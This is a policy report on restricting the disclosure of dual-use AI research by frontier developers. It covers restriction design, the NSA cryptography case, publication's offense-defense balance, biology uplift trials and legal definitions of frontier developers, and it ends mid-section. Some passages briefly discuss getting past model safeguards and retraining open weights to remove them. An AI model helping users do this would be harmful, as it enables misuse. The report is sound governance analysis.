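# Restricting the disclosure of dual-use AI research by frontier developers rather than the public

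## What a disclosure restriction consists of and whom it can bind

A disclosure restriction is a rule that forbids, delays or attaches conditions to the release of information. Governments have long applied such rules to nuclear weapon designs, military technology and some patents. By late 2026 the United States government was considering one for research at frontier developers, the few organisations that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American examples. Laws that single out such firms define them differently, by computing power, revenue, capability or official designation.

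Some of what these firms learn is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) applied the term to both AI systems and the knowledge of how to design them. The systems can uncover dangerous facts. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The danger from design knowledge is less direct. A better training method does no harm by itself, but whoever has it can build a more capable model with the same chips, or an equally capable model with fewer.

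Suppose a researcher changes a training algorithm and gets an equally good model for a tenth of the computation. Models become cheaper, electricity bills fall, and more firms can compete. But a model that only a handful of companies could afford also comes within reach of many more groups, some of them hostile. This kind of knowledge, called an algorithmic insight, can be harder to keep secret than model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model, because weights fill enormous files while an insight may fit in a paragraph or in somebody's memory.

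### The six parts of a restriction

A legislator worried about the cheaper method might write this rule. For twelve months, no frontier developer may publish, export or privately share any method that cuts the cost of training by more than half, unless the method is already public. Developers may still share such methods with a designated government agency. This rule is hypothetical, but any real one has to specify the same six things: the information it covers, the acts it forbids, the parties it binds, the permitted recipients, the duration and the exemptions.

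The National Security Agency (NSA), which does code-breaking and eavesdropping for the US government, has sent AI companies proposed rules for AI-powered research on cryptography, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Reuters could not determine whether the agency intends the rules as formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

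The information covered can be narrow or very broad. The invented rule covers methods whose saving exceeds a stated threshold. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit all research that might make AI models more efficient to train, including much ordinary computer science. A restriction can also cover only some parts of a finding, such as the method, the code, the size of the saving, or the fact that such a saving is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that the cryptographic weaknesses they found exist and that the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share them, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Knowing only that a finding is possible still has some value to a rival, who learns that the search is worth funding.

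A restriction can cover publishing, exporting or privately sharing a finding. Publishing makes it available to anyone. Exporting means sending it abroad or, under US law, can mean showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. Private sharing includes telling an investor, a supplier or a competitor. A rule that covered only publication would still let the laboratory sell its cheaper method to anyone it liked.

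None of these is the same as a ban on doing the research, though the NSA case mixes the two. Reuters's sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. VandeHei (2026) had reported the request a day earlier in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* and thought it unclear whether every company had complied. A pause goes further than a disclosure restriction because it stops the finding from being made, so even its would-be discoverer doesn't have it.

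The invented rule binds a company. The NSA's reported proposals would at least partly bind individuals, because they would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. Reuters could not establish how widely the agency planned to apply the proposals, so it is not yet clear whom they would bind. There is a case for binding the firm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that regulation should address the risks of a developer's activities as a whole, and gave the handling of new algorithmic secrets as an example of an activity unrelated to the properties of any particular model.

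Permitted recipients are the people the bound party may still speak to. The NSA is considering a requirement that it get the first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. A list of recipients can exclude the author. One of Reuters's sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and no longer be able to read it.

The duration of a restriction is easier to set for some findings than for others. A weakness in old cryptography is much less dangerous once everyone has moved to new cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A restriction on the cheaper training method has no such end point, because there is nothing to repair. Silence is useful until others find the method, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. For access to models, governments have so far considered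 periods of weeks. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes a 2026 executive order that asks developers to let the government use certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that this preview is voluntary and that a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

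Exemptions can undo a disclosure restriction. The hypothetical rule exempts any method that is already public, so a single paper by an outsider would free every laboratory bound by the rule to disclose the method it described. A rule may also need exemptions to be workable. American AI companies employ foreign experts in many countries, and under the NSA's proposals they would have to seek exemptions for these experts or confine key research to American staff.

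### Two meanings of "limited to frontier developers"

"Restricting the disclosure of dual-use AI research by frontier developers rather than the public" can mean that only frontier developers must stay silent, or that only they may receive the information.

If only frontier developers must stay silent, the laboratory that found the tenfold saving may not publish it, while a university group that hits on the same idea a month later may post it online that afternoon. If only frontier developers may receive it, the laboratory can pass the method to its rivals and to nobody else, and the university group has to work it out alone. A looser version of such sharing appears in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario about how governments might manage advanced AI. It considers giving technical information to academics and rival AI companies without publishing it, so that the companies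 can check each other for reckless or illegal conduct. (The plan prefers full publication.)

In this report, a developer-only rule means one that bars frontier developers from disclosing dual-use research but leaves everyone else free to disclose it. Sharing among developers alone is a form of tiered disclosure. One statute could do both, in which case the restricted firms would be the only ones with the cheaper method until an outsider rediscovered it, and the restriction would partly benefit them.

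Three other instruments are related to disclosure restrictions. Export controls ban the transfer of certain technology or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals, or require a licence for it. Publication norms are voluntary customs about what to hold back. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts one example, the decision of Leo Szilard and other physicists to withhold papers on nuclear fission from 1940. Tiered disclosure gives different groups different amounts of information or access. For example, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that AI laboratories give priority to national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and the teams that respond to attacks.

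### Restrictions and duties

A disclosure duty is the opposite of a restriction, since it requires somebody to publish or report. Proposals for such duties tend to name the same companies. For instance, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that frontier companies publicly share information about how far they are automating their own research, so that outsiders can make better policy and do better safety work.

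A firm can have a duty to disclose a finding to one audience and be restricted from disclosing it to another. The cryptography case followed this pattern, although the companies describe their conduct as cooperation and cite no legal order. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the government promptly, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA and two other US government bodies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The public thus learned that the weaknesses existed, but the government knew much more about them. If the NSA had a compulsory first look at such findings, reporting them to the government would become a duty.

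A rule can also require developers to disclose some kinds of material and withhold others. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* favours an arrangement in which frontier projects would open nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation to the public but keep the model weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive material inside guarded data centres. A laboratory would then have to reveal the tenfold saving almost at once, but guard the model it trained with that saving.

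A restriction on disclosure can conflict with a duty to disclose when both cover the same fact. Suppose the law requires a laboratory to publish its training costs regularly, and a restriction covers a new method that lowers them. The next figures will show a sudden drop. The laboratory can comply with both rules only if the restriction covers the method but not the size of the saving. A legislator who wants the saving kept secret too must specify which rule takes precedence.

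### One finding, four holders

Who the restriction binds matters most when a finding changes hands or when two people make it independently. The cheaper training method, for example, could belong to a large laboratory, a university group, a former employee of the laboratory or a journalist.

A developer-only rule binds the laboratory but not the university group, which could realistically find some of the same methods itself. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate by Peter Barnett of the computing power behind the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half of the innovations needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or roughly 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations in total. That is more than an ordinary consumer has, but within reach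 of a university department. But many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, as Scher also points out, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. The group might therefore have the method without knowing how valuable it is. The laboratory can run the large experiment and would know, so a rule that silenced it would keep both the method and the confirmation of its value from the group.

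A rule that binds organisations does not, on its face, cover their former employees. They may still owe the company secrecy under a contract, but the company can choose whether to enforce it. A legislator could close this gap by naming current and former staff in the rule. The gap is worth closing because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* expects departing researchers to be the main route by which algorithms leak from a secured site. Its very rough guess is that about 47% of algorithmic progress would leak from a project whose researchers could come and go, and about 14% from one that did not let them leave or send information out.

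If a former employee of a frontier developer tells a journalist about restricted research, the developer-only rule does not cover the journalist's article, because the journalist is not a frontier developer.

A rule on the information itself instead binds everyone who holds the method, however they came by it. The American model is the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapon design information by default, a doctrine nicknamed "born secret". Mark and Scher examine a similar scheme for AI, in which government agencies could classify research done outside government, and people who published it would face consequences like those for releasing other classified information. All four holders would have to keep the method secret, including the university group that developed it independently.

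An intermediate rule would bind only the people and organizations that pose the most risk. In a study of how governments could check compliance with a treaty that halted frontier AI research, Scher calls these "high-risk organizations and researchers", meaning those whose expertise, resources or similar legitimate work make them relatively likely to do important forbidden research. One mechanism in the study would require them to submit results for review before publication. Scher quotes estimates of the group's size that run from thousands of people, if it includes only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company, and considers tens of thousands reasonable.

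| Holder of the method | Does a developer-only rule bind them? | Does a rule on high-risk organisations and researchers? | Does a rule on the information itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University group | No | If its expertise or work qualifies | Yes |
| Former employee | Only if the rule names former staff | Very probably | Yes |
| Journalist | No | No | Yes |

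A rule on the information itself, shown in the last column, is the most complete restriction and the hardest to enforce. A regulator can easily find Anthropic or Google, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight chips in the world. The rule would therefore bind many people whom no authority could identify until they published.

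## Which AI findings are dangerous to publish, and when publication helps defenders more

After deciding whom a disclosure law covers, legislators must still decide what information it prohibits them from disclosing. AI research produces several kinds of information, and a would-be attacker gains something different from each.

### Six kinds of information

| Kind | Who usually holds it | What it adds for a malicious user | Can anyone undo a release? |
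|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer that trained the model, or anyone at all if the model is open-weight | The whole model, out of its developer's sight | No |
| Algorithmic insights | Frontier developers, some academics and smaller firms | Cheaper or better training, for those with chips and engineers | No |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Developers, outside testers, some government bodies | A hint about which model is worth misusing, and for what | No, though a score goes out of date |
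| Weaknesses in model safeguards | Developers, hired testers, users who stumble on them | Help that the model would normally refuse to give | Partly: a developer can fix a model it hosts, but not copies of open weights |
| Hazardous training data | Whoever collected it, often from public sources | Knowledge to train into a model that lacks it | No |
| Scientific results that models produce | The developer or customer who ran the model | Anything from nothing to a new means of attack | No, but a remedy may limit the harm |

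Of the things a developer can publish, a model's weights give an attacker the most at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A malicious user can retrain it to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy, and if the developer later finds a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install it. However, the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

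An algorithmic insight is even harder to use, because the user must still train a model with it. It also helps everyone who trains models, for any purpose, so restricting it would also hinder harmless uses. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, therefore expected restrictions on such insights to be "blunt". They still thought researchers should sometimes withhold one, and that in extreme cases governments might consider secrecy orders on patents.

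Many developers now test for dangerous capabilities under voluntary safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Developers can publish anything from a single score to the full test. An attacker learns little from a score but could learn a lot from the marking scheme for a weapons test, because it lists what a good plan contains. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, gives the scores from a biological-weapons test but explains that the experts who designed the marking scheme left out several key items in case the scheme itself became a hazard.

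A weakness in a model's safeguards lets people get help that the model would normally refuse. The danger depends on what the model can do, so the same weakness may be harmless in a weak model and serious in a strong one. A developer that hosts the model can fix the weakness for every user at once.

There is less evidence about hazardous training data. Reflection filtered personal information and sexual content out of Beam's training text, and plans filters for specific harms in later models. A good filter of that kind would also produce a sorted collection of dangerous material, which would probably be more useful to an attacker than the unsorted web.

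A rule that covered only "AI research" might miss scientific results from models, because those results may belong to other fields. OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test of whether GPT-5 could improve Gibson assembly, a standard method for joining pieces of DNA. An improved method would be a finding in biology, just as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography are findings in mathematics.

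### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them objected that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before making them public.

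In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that both sides of the debate over publishing AI research relied too heavily on comparisons with the disclosure of software flaws. Publishing those flaws often improves security, but only because of particular features of software, and other fields differ. They proposed examining the equivalent features of each kind of research.

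The danger of publishing a finding depends first on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it or by hearing of it from one another. If they would, publication adds little. Researchers often make a similar excuse, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because it would let everyone publish on the ground that somebody else will. They argue that a researcher should instead ask what the whole field should do.

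The danger also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and the attack may need equipment, money or practical skill that the paper doesn't provide. Defensive research can also help an attacker, since a description of a detector shows what to evade. The people who gain most from publication are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in that zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps groups that could almost have reached it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help those who can't afford the training. For the tenfold cheaper training method, the zone would contain groups with plenty of chips and competent engineers but no first-rate research team.

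Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. If it is new to them, publication can help by giving them ideas for a fix or by warning them that they need one. How much this helps depends on how many more people start working on the problem and on whether a good defence exists. Instructions for enriching uranium, for example, don't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

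Finally, a fix has to reach the people at risk. This is easy when a company can change the code of its own website in one place, but harder when the flaw is in physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the same building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building and give up the convenience of a master key.

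Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses exposed by AI research would often be hard to patch, because AI imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Automatic detection of fakes offers limited help, because an attacker can train a model against the detector, and a detector for telephone calls might require surveillance of everyone's conversations.

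They also noted that the defenders in 2020 were often large technology companies such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and could probably have found the insight themselves. Publication would then teach the defenders little but weaker attackers a good deal. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

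That pessimistic conclusion fits some of the six kinds better than others. It was based on examples of text generators and cloned voices. Models now also find software flaws, which are as easy to patch as those found by humans. Weaknesses in a hosted model's safeguards are similar. The conclusion fits weights and algorithmic insights better, because once they are published, no patch can stop others from running or training a capable model.

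### Two cases with invented numbers

The framework has no formula, but an example with illustrative figures shows how the four considerations interact. Suppose ten groups would misuse a piece of knowledge if they had it, and each would then do one unit of damage a month to whatever is unprotected.

| | Flaw in widely used software | Method for making a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that would have it anyway | 4 | 1 |
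| Time until a fix is ready | 1 month | More than a year |
| Share of targets that the fix protects | 90% | None within the year |
| Damage in a year if the finder tells nobody | 48 | 12 |
| Damage in a year if the finder publishes | 15 | 120 |

If the finder of the software flaw tells nobody, four groups exploit it for twelve months and do 48 units of damage. If the finder instead tells the software's maker, waits a month for the patch and then publishes, the four groups do 4 units of damage in the first month. All ten groups then know about the flaw, but only a tenth of the machines are still open to attack, so they do 10 × 0.1 × 11 = 11 units over the next eleven months, which brings the total to 15.

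The finder could also tell only the maker. If a quiet patch protected the same 90% of machines, the damage would be 8.4 units, because six of the groups would never learn of the flaw. Publication is still better if the quiet patch would protect fewer than three-quarters of the machines, which could happen if users ignored an unexplained update. The benefit of publishing a flaw therefore depends largely on how many more users install the patch because they were warned.

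In the virus case, one group does 12 units of damage in the year if the method stays secret, and publication raises the total to 120. Even an unusually quick vaccine, ready after ten months and protecting half the population, would lower that only to 110. Each unit of damage would also be far worse than in the software case. The total depends most on how many groups could carry out the method. If only two of the ten had the laboratory skill, publication would lead to 24 units of damage, double the total under secrecy but a fifth of the total if all ten had the skill.

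### The case for openness

This arithmetic leaves out the ordinary benefits of science. Shevlane and Dafoe excluded them deliberately and warned that they could outweigh a loss of security. Tse and colleagues give the most complete recent account of these benefits. They work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. Z.AI has an obvious interest in the answer, but the arguments are good.

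A developer's account of its own model is hard to trust until someone else has repeated the work. Outsiders with the weights can look for bugs and biases and check whether the model behaves as the developer claimed. They can also attack it with the tools a real attacker would use, which tests it more realistically than sending it questions through a website. Full replication also requires the training data and code, which is an argument for publishing more than most "open" developers now do.

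Safety research depends on openness too. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often requires direct access to the weights. If only developers have the weights, only their staff and chosen partners can do much of this work, and other researchers can't correct their mistakes. Open models also help defenders, because a security team can run one on its own machines, adapt it to search for flaws in its own systems, and keep using it whether or not the developer approves.

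Publishing models and methods also benefits people who aren't thinking about security. A hospital can run an open model on its own premises and keep patients' records there. People who speak a language with few speakers can adapt an open model to it when no large company would. Published methods let poorer laboratories build on the work of richer ones.

The last argument is that if a few companies keep both the models and the knowledge of how to build them, they also have the power to decide who benefits and what outsiders may know about the risks. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that open research lets people see what projects a laboratory is running, which they need to know to hold it accountable. Restricting publication for safety reasons could therefore make it harder for outsiders to find out whether a laboratory is safe.

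These arguments are stronger for some of the six kinds of information than for others. They are very strong for capability test scores, which the public needs and attackers can barely use. They give almost no reason to publish a safeguard weakness before the developer has fixed it. For weights and algorithmic insights, the same release produces both the benefits and the danger, so the decision depends on how large the danger is.

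### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. A model that repeats a dangerous recipe adds little risk if a search engine already finds it, but a model that also explains why a user's attempt failed may add a lot.

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered this question for open model weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its review, set out three options for the government: restrict the release of weights, monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept or even promote openness. Restriction might keep biological design tools from people who wanted weapons. But it would slow safety research, could drive talent abroad, and would leave the danger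 in place if other countries kept releasing models. Monitoring would be expensive for the government and might force companies to reveal trade secrets, while a hands-off policy would leave the government less able to anticipate risks.

There was little evidence to decide between them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the NTIA that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature would help someone develop a weapon.

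Even with better measurements, the answer depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. GovAI found that some companies' safety policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

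*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* narrows the baselines for measuring a model's added risk to two: a world without modern AI, or a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, total risk can rise gradually. If each new model raises the existing risk by 5%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the total has risen by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last one "bad risk management policy".

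Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Reflection's assessment of Beam shows how much the baseline matters. Reflection rated Beam's effect "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber weapons and for loss of control, which under its policy means Beam adds no material threat compared with similar open-weight models. That may well be true even if all of those models are more dangerous than anything available in 2023. On one test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 open models that Reflection compared scored above the reference level for human experts.

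### How much models help non-experts

Several trials published in 2026 directly tested whether such scores mean that an untrained person with a model could do what an expert can. The results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or at a laboratory bench.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biological experience difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information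 with potential for misuse.

In a laboratory trial, by contrast, novices with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than those without them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Of the 77 with AI models and the internet, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The companies had switched off their safety filters for the trial, so filters don't explain the poor result. The group with AI models did poorly partly because the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

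Participants who had the models still got further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with the models slightly lowering the chance of success or substantially raising it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the two trials together suggest that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

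Planning an attack is somewhere in between. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased Amazon model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in a second test the model no longer met it.

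Amazon repaired the weakness before publishing the result, which is close to good practice with software flaws. But the content filter works only while Amazon runs the model itself. If Amazon had released the weights, users could have undone the retraining and run the model without the filter.

Reflection ran a smaller trial for Beam, a model whose weights it did intend to release. Twenty people without scientific training spent five hours writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous historical virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but seventeen of the twenty people scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. Twenty people are too few to establish that, and a larger trial would need to look for rare successes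 like the one high score.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. The 57 problem-solvers and the 153 laboratory novices used systems from mid-2025, which were well over a year out of date by December 2026. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks that also need software skills, leading models already match or exceed human experts, so the weak laboratory result may no longer hold. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a new trial every six months and for pilot studies of how much models help experts, who already have the bench skills that novices lack. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the models' real-world effect.

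All of these trials measured what people can do with a finished model. They are good evidence about releasing weights, and fair evidence about disclosing safeguard weaknesses, which give people fuller use of a model they can already access. They provide almost no evidence about publishing algorithmic insights. A cheaper training method helps a novice in a laboratory only indirectly, by helping another organisation build a model the novice might use, perhaps a year later and without the safeguards, and no trial has measured how often that happens.

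## Criteria that identify a frontier developer

A rule that applies only to frontier developers needs a criterion for deciding which companies it covers. Legislators and officials have tried four: the computing power a company uses to train its models, the money it earns or spends, how well its models do in capability tests, and whether an official has named it. For a disclosure restriction, what matters is how likely a company is to make a dangerous finding before others do. All four criteria are proxies for that likelihood, and they fail in different cases.

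California's law on frontier AI requires the state's technology department to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Early notice would matter even more for a restriction on disclosure, because a company that learns too late that the rule covers it may already have published.

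### Three legal definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to foundation models, which learn from broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

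New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same two numbers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York joins California*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

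The European Union's AI Act classifies models and imposes the resulting duties on their providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training computation exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider can contest this presumption, but according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, the provider must rebut it and may have to notify the Commission before training finishes.

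### From a disclosure duty to a restriction

The two state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) lists both laws among measures that compel disclosure. A developer whose model falls under the EU classification must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks.

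A legislature could copy any of these definitions into a rule that forbids disclosure, but mistakes about which companies to cover would then do more harm. If SB 53 wrongly covers a small company, the company has to publish a page with its contact details, the model's release date and supported languages, and a few similar facts. If a restriction wrongly covered the same company, its researchers could not publish their work. Wrongly leaving a company out would also be worse under a restriction, because the state can ask for a missing report later, but nobody can take back a published training method.

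SB 53 also has two provisions that a restriction would have to accommodate. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, if they describe the kind of material they removed and why. It also forbids contracts that stop safety staff from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger to the public. Unless the legislature repealed that protection, a restriction would have to allow disclosure to those officials.

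The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exemption is reasonable in a law about products but awkward for a disclosure restriction, which largely concerns what laboratories learn before they have a product.

### Training compute

Computing power is a proxy for capability, since models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the case for using it: a company can measure it, knows it before training begins, and needs expensive hardware to get it. Suppose a company plans to run 20,000 chips for 150 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The total is 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just over the American threshold,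 and the company can calculate this before training starts. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from the number of chips and the electricity bill, but they need the developer's records for an exact figure.

De Mooy nevertheless calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and lists ways around it. A developer can plan its training to stay just below the threshold, or improve a model afterwards with methods that use little computation. California and New York address the second problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, but this helps only when the extra training is large. If a developer starts with a model at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and uses another 10<sup>23</sup> to teach it to find software flaws, the total rises by 0.2% and stays at about half the threshold, even if the model has become much better at hacking.

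Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, is another gap. Under the European guidelines, the larger model's computation also counts in determining whether a distilled version is general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). SB 53 has no explicit rule about distillation. An early draft of the RAISE Act defined the technique, but the amended version does not.

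A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. A new company that had the training method needing a tenth of the compute could use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to build a model that used to need 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and so never become a frontier developer under either state law. As chips get cheaper, companies well behind the frontier will cross the threshold. The EU can respond fairly quickly because the Commission may amend the threshold itself, and is expected to do so as algorithms and hardware improve, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. California chose a slower method. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the definition with the annual recommendations, which only the legislature can put into effect.

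The main weakness of a compute threshold for a disclosure restriction is that it measures the size of a company's largest model, while many useful findings come from far smaller experiments. About half the innovations in Barnett's estimate required no more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. A regulator can therefore use the threshold to identify which companies are able to test a method at full scale, but not who is likely to think of one.

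### Revenue and research spending

California and New York use revenue as a proxy for resources, reserving their heaviest duties for developers that take in more than $500 million a year and can therefore afford compliance staff. Revenue is easy to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities. A revenue test alone would also cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets, so both laws apply it only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold.

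The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could build a leading model and never qualify. A small research team inside a conglomerate would qualify as soon as it crossed the compute threshold, because its affiliates' revenue counts. The $500 million threshold was partly a political compromise. The Assembly's analysis lists the increase from $100 million among the changes that legislators made to address opposition to the bill.

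An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models, including at least one model that cost more than $5 million. The draft excluded universities. The final amendment replaced this spending test with the revenue test, which narrowed the group of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

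For a restriction on research, spending is probably a better guide than revenue because it pays for the findings. A spending test would also cover a laboratory that has rich investors but no customers. A broader test could count spending on all AI research, not only training runs, and so include a company that does a great deal of research but has not yet trained a large model. Such spending would be harder to check than revenue, because the company itself decides which salaries and chips to record as research, and a laboratory that gets computing power from a shareholder may record very little spending.

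### Measured capability

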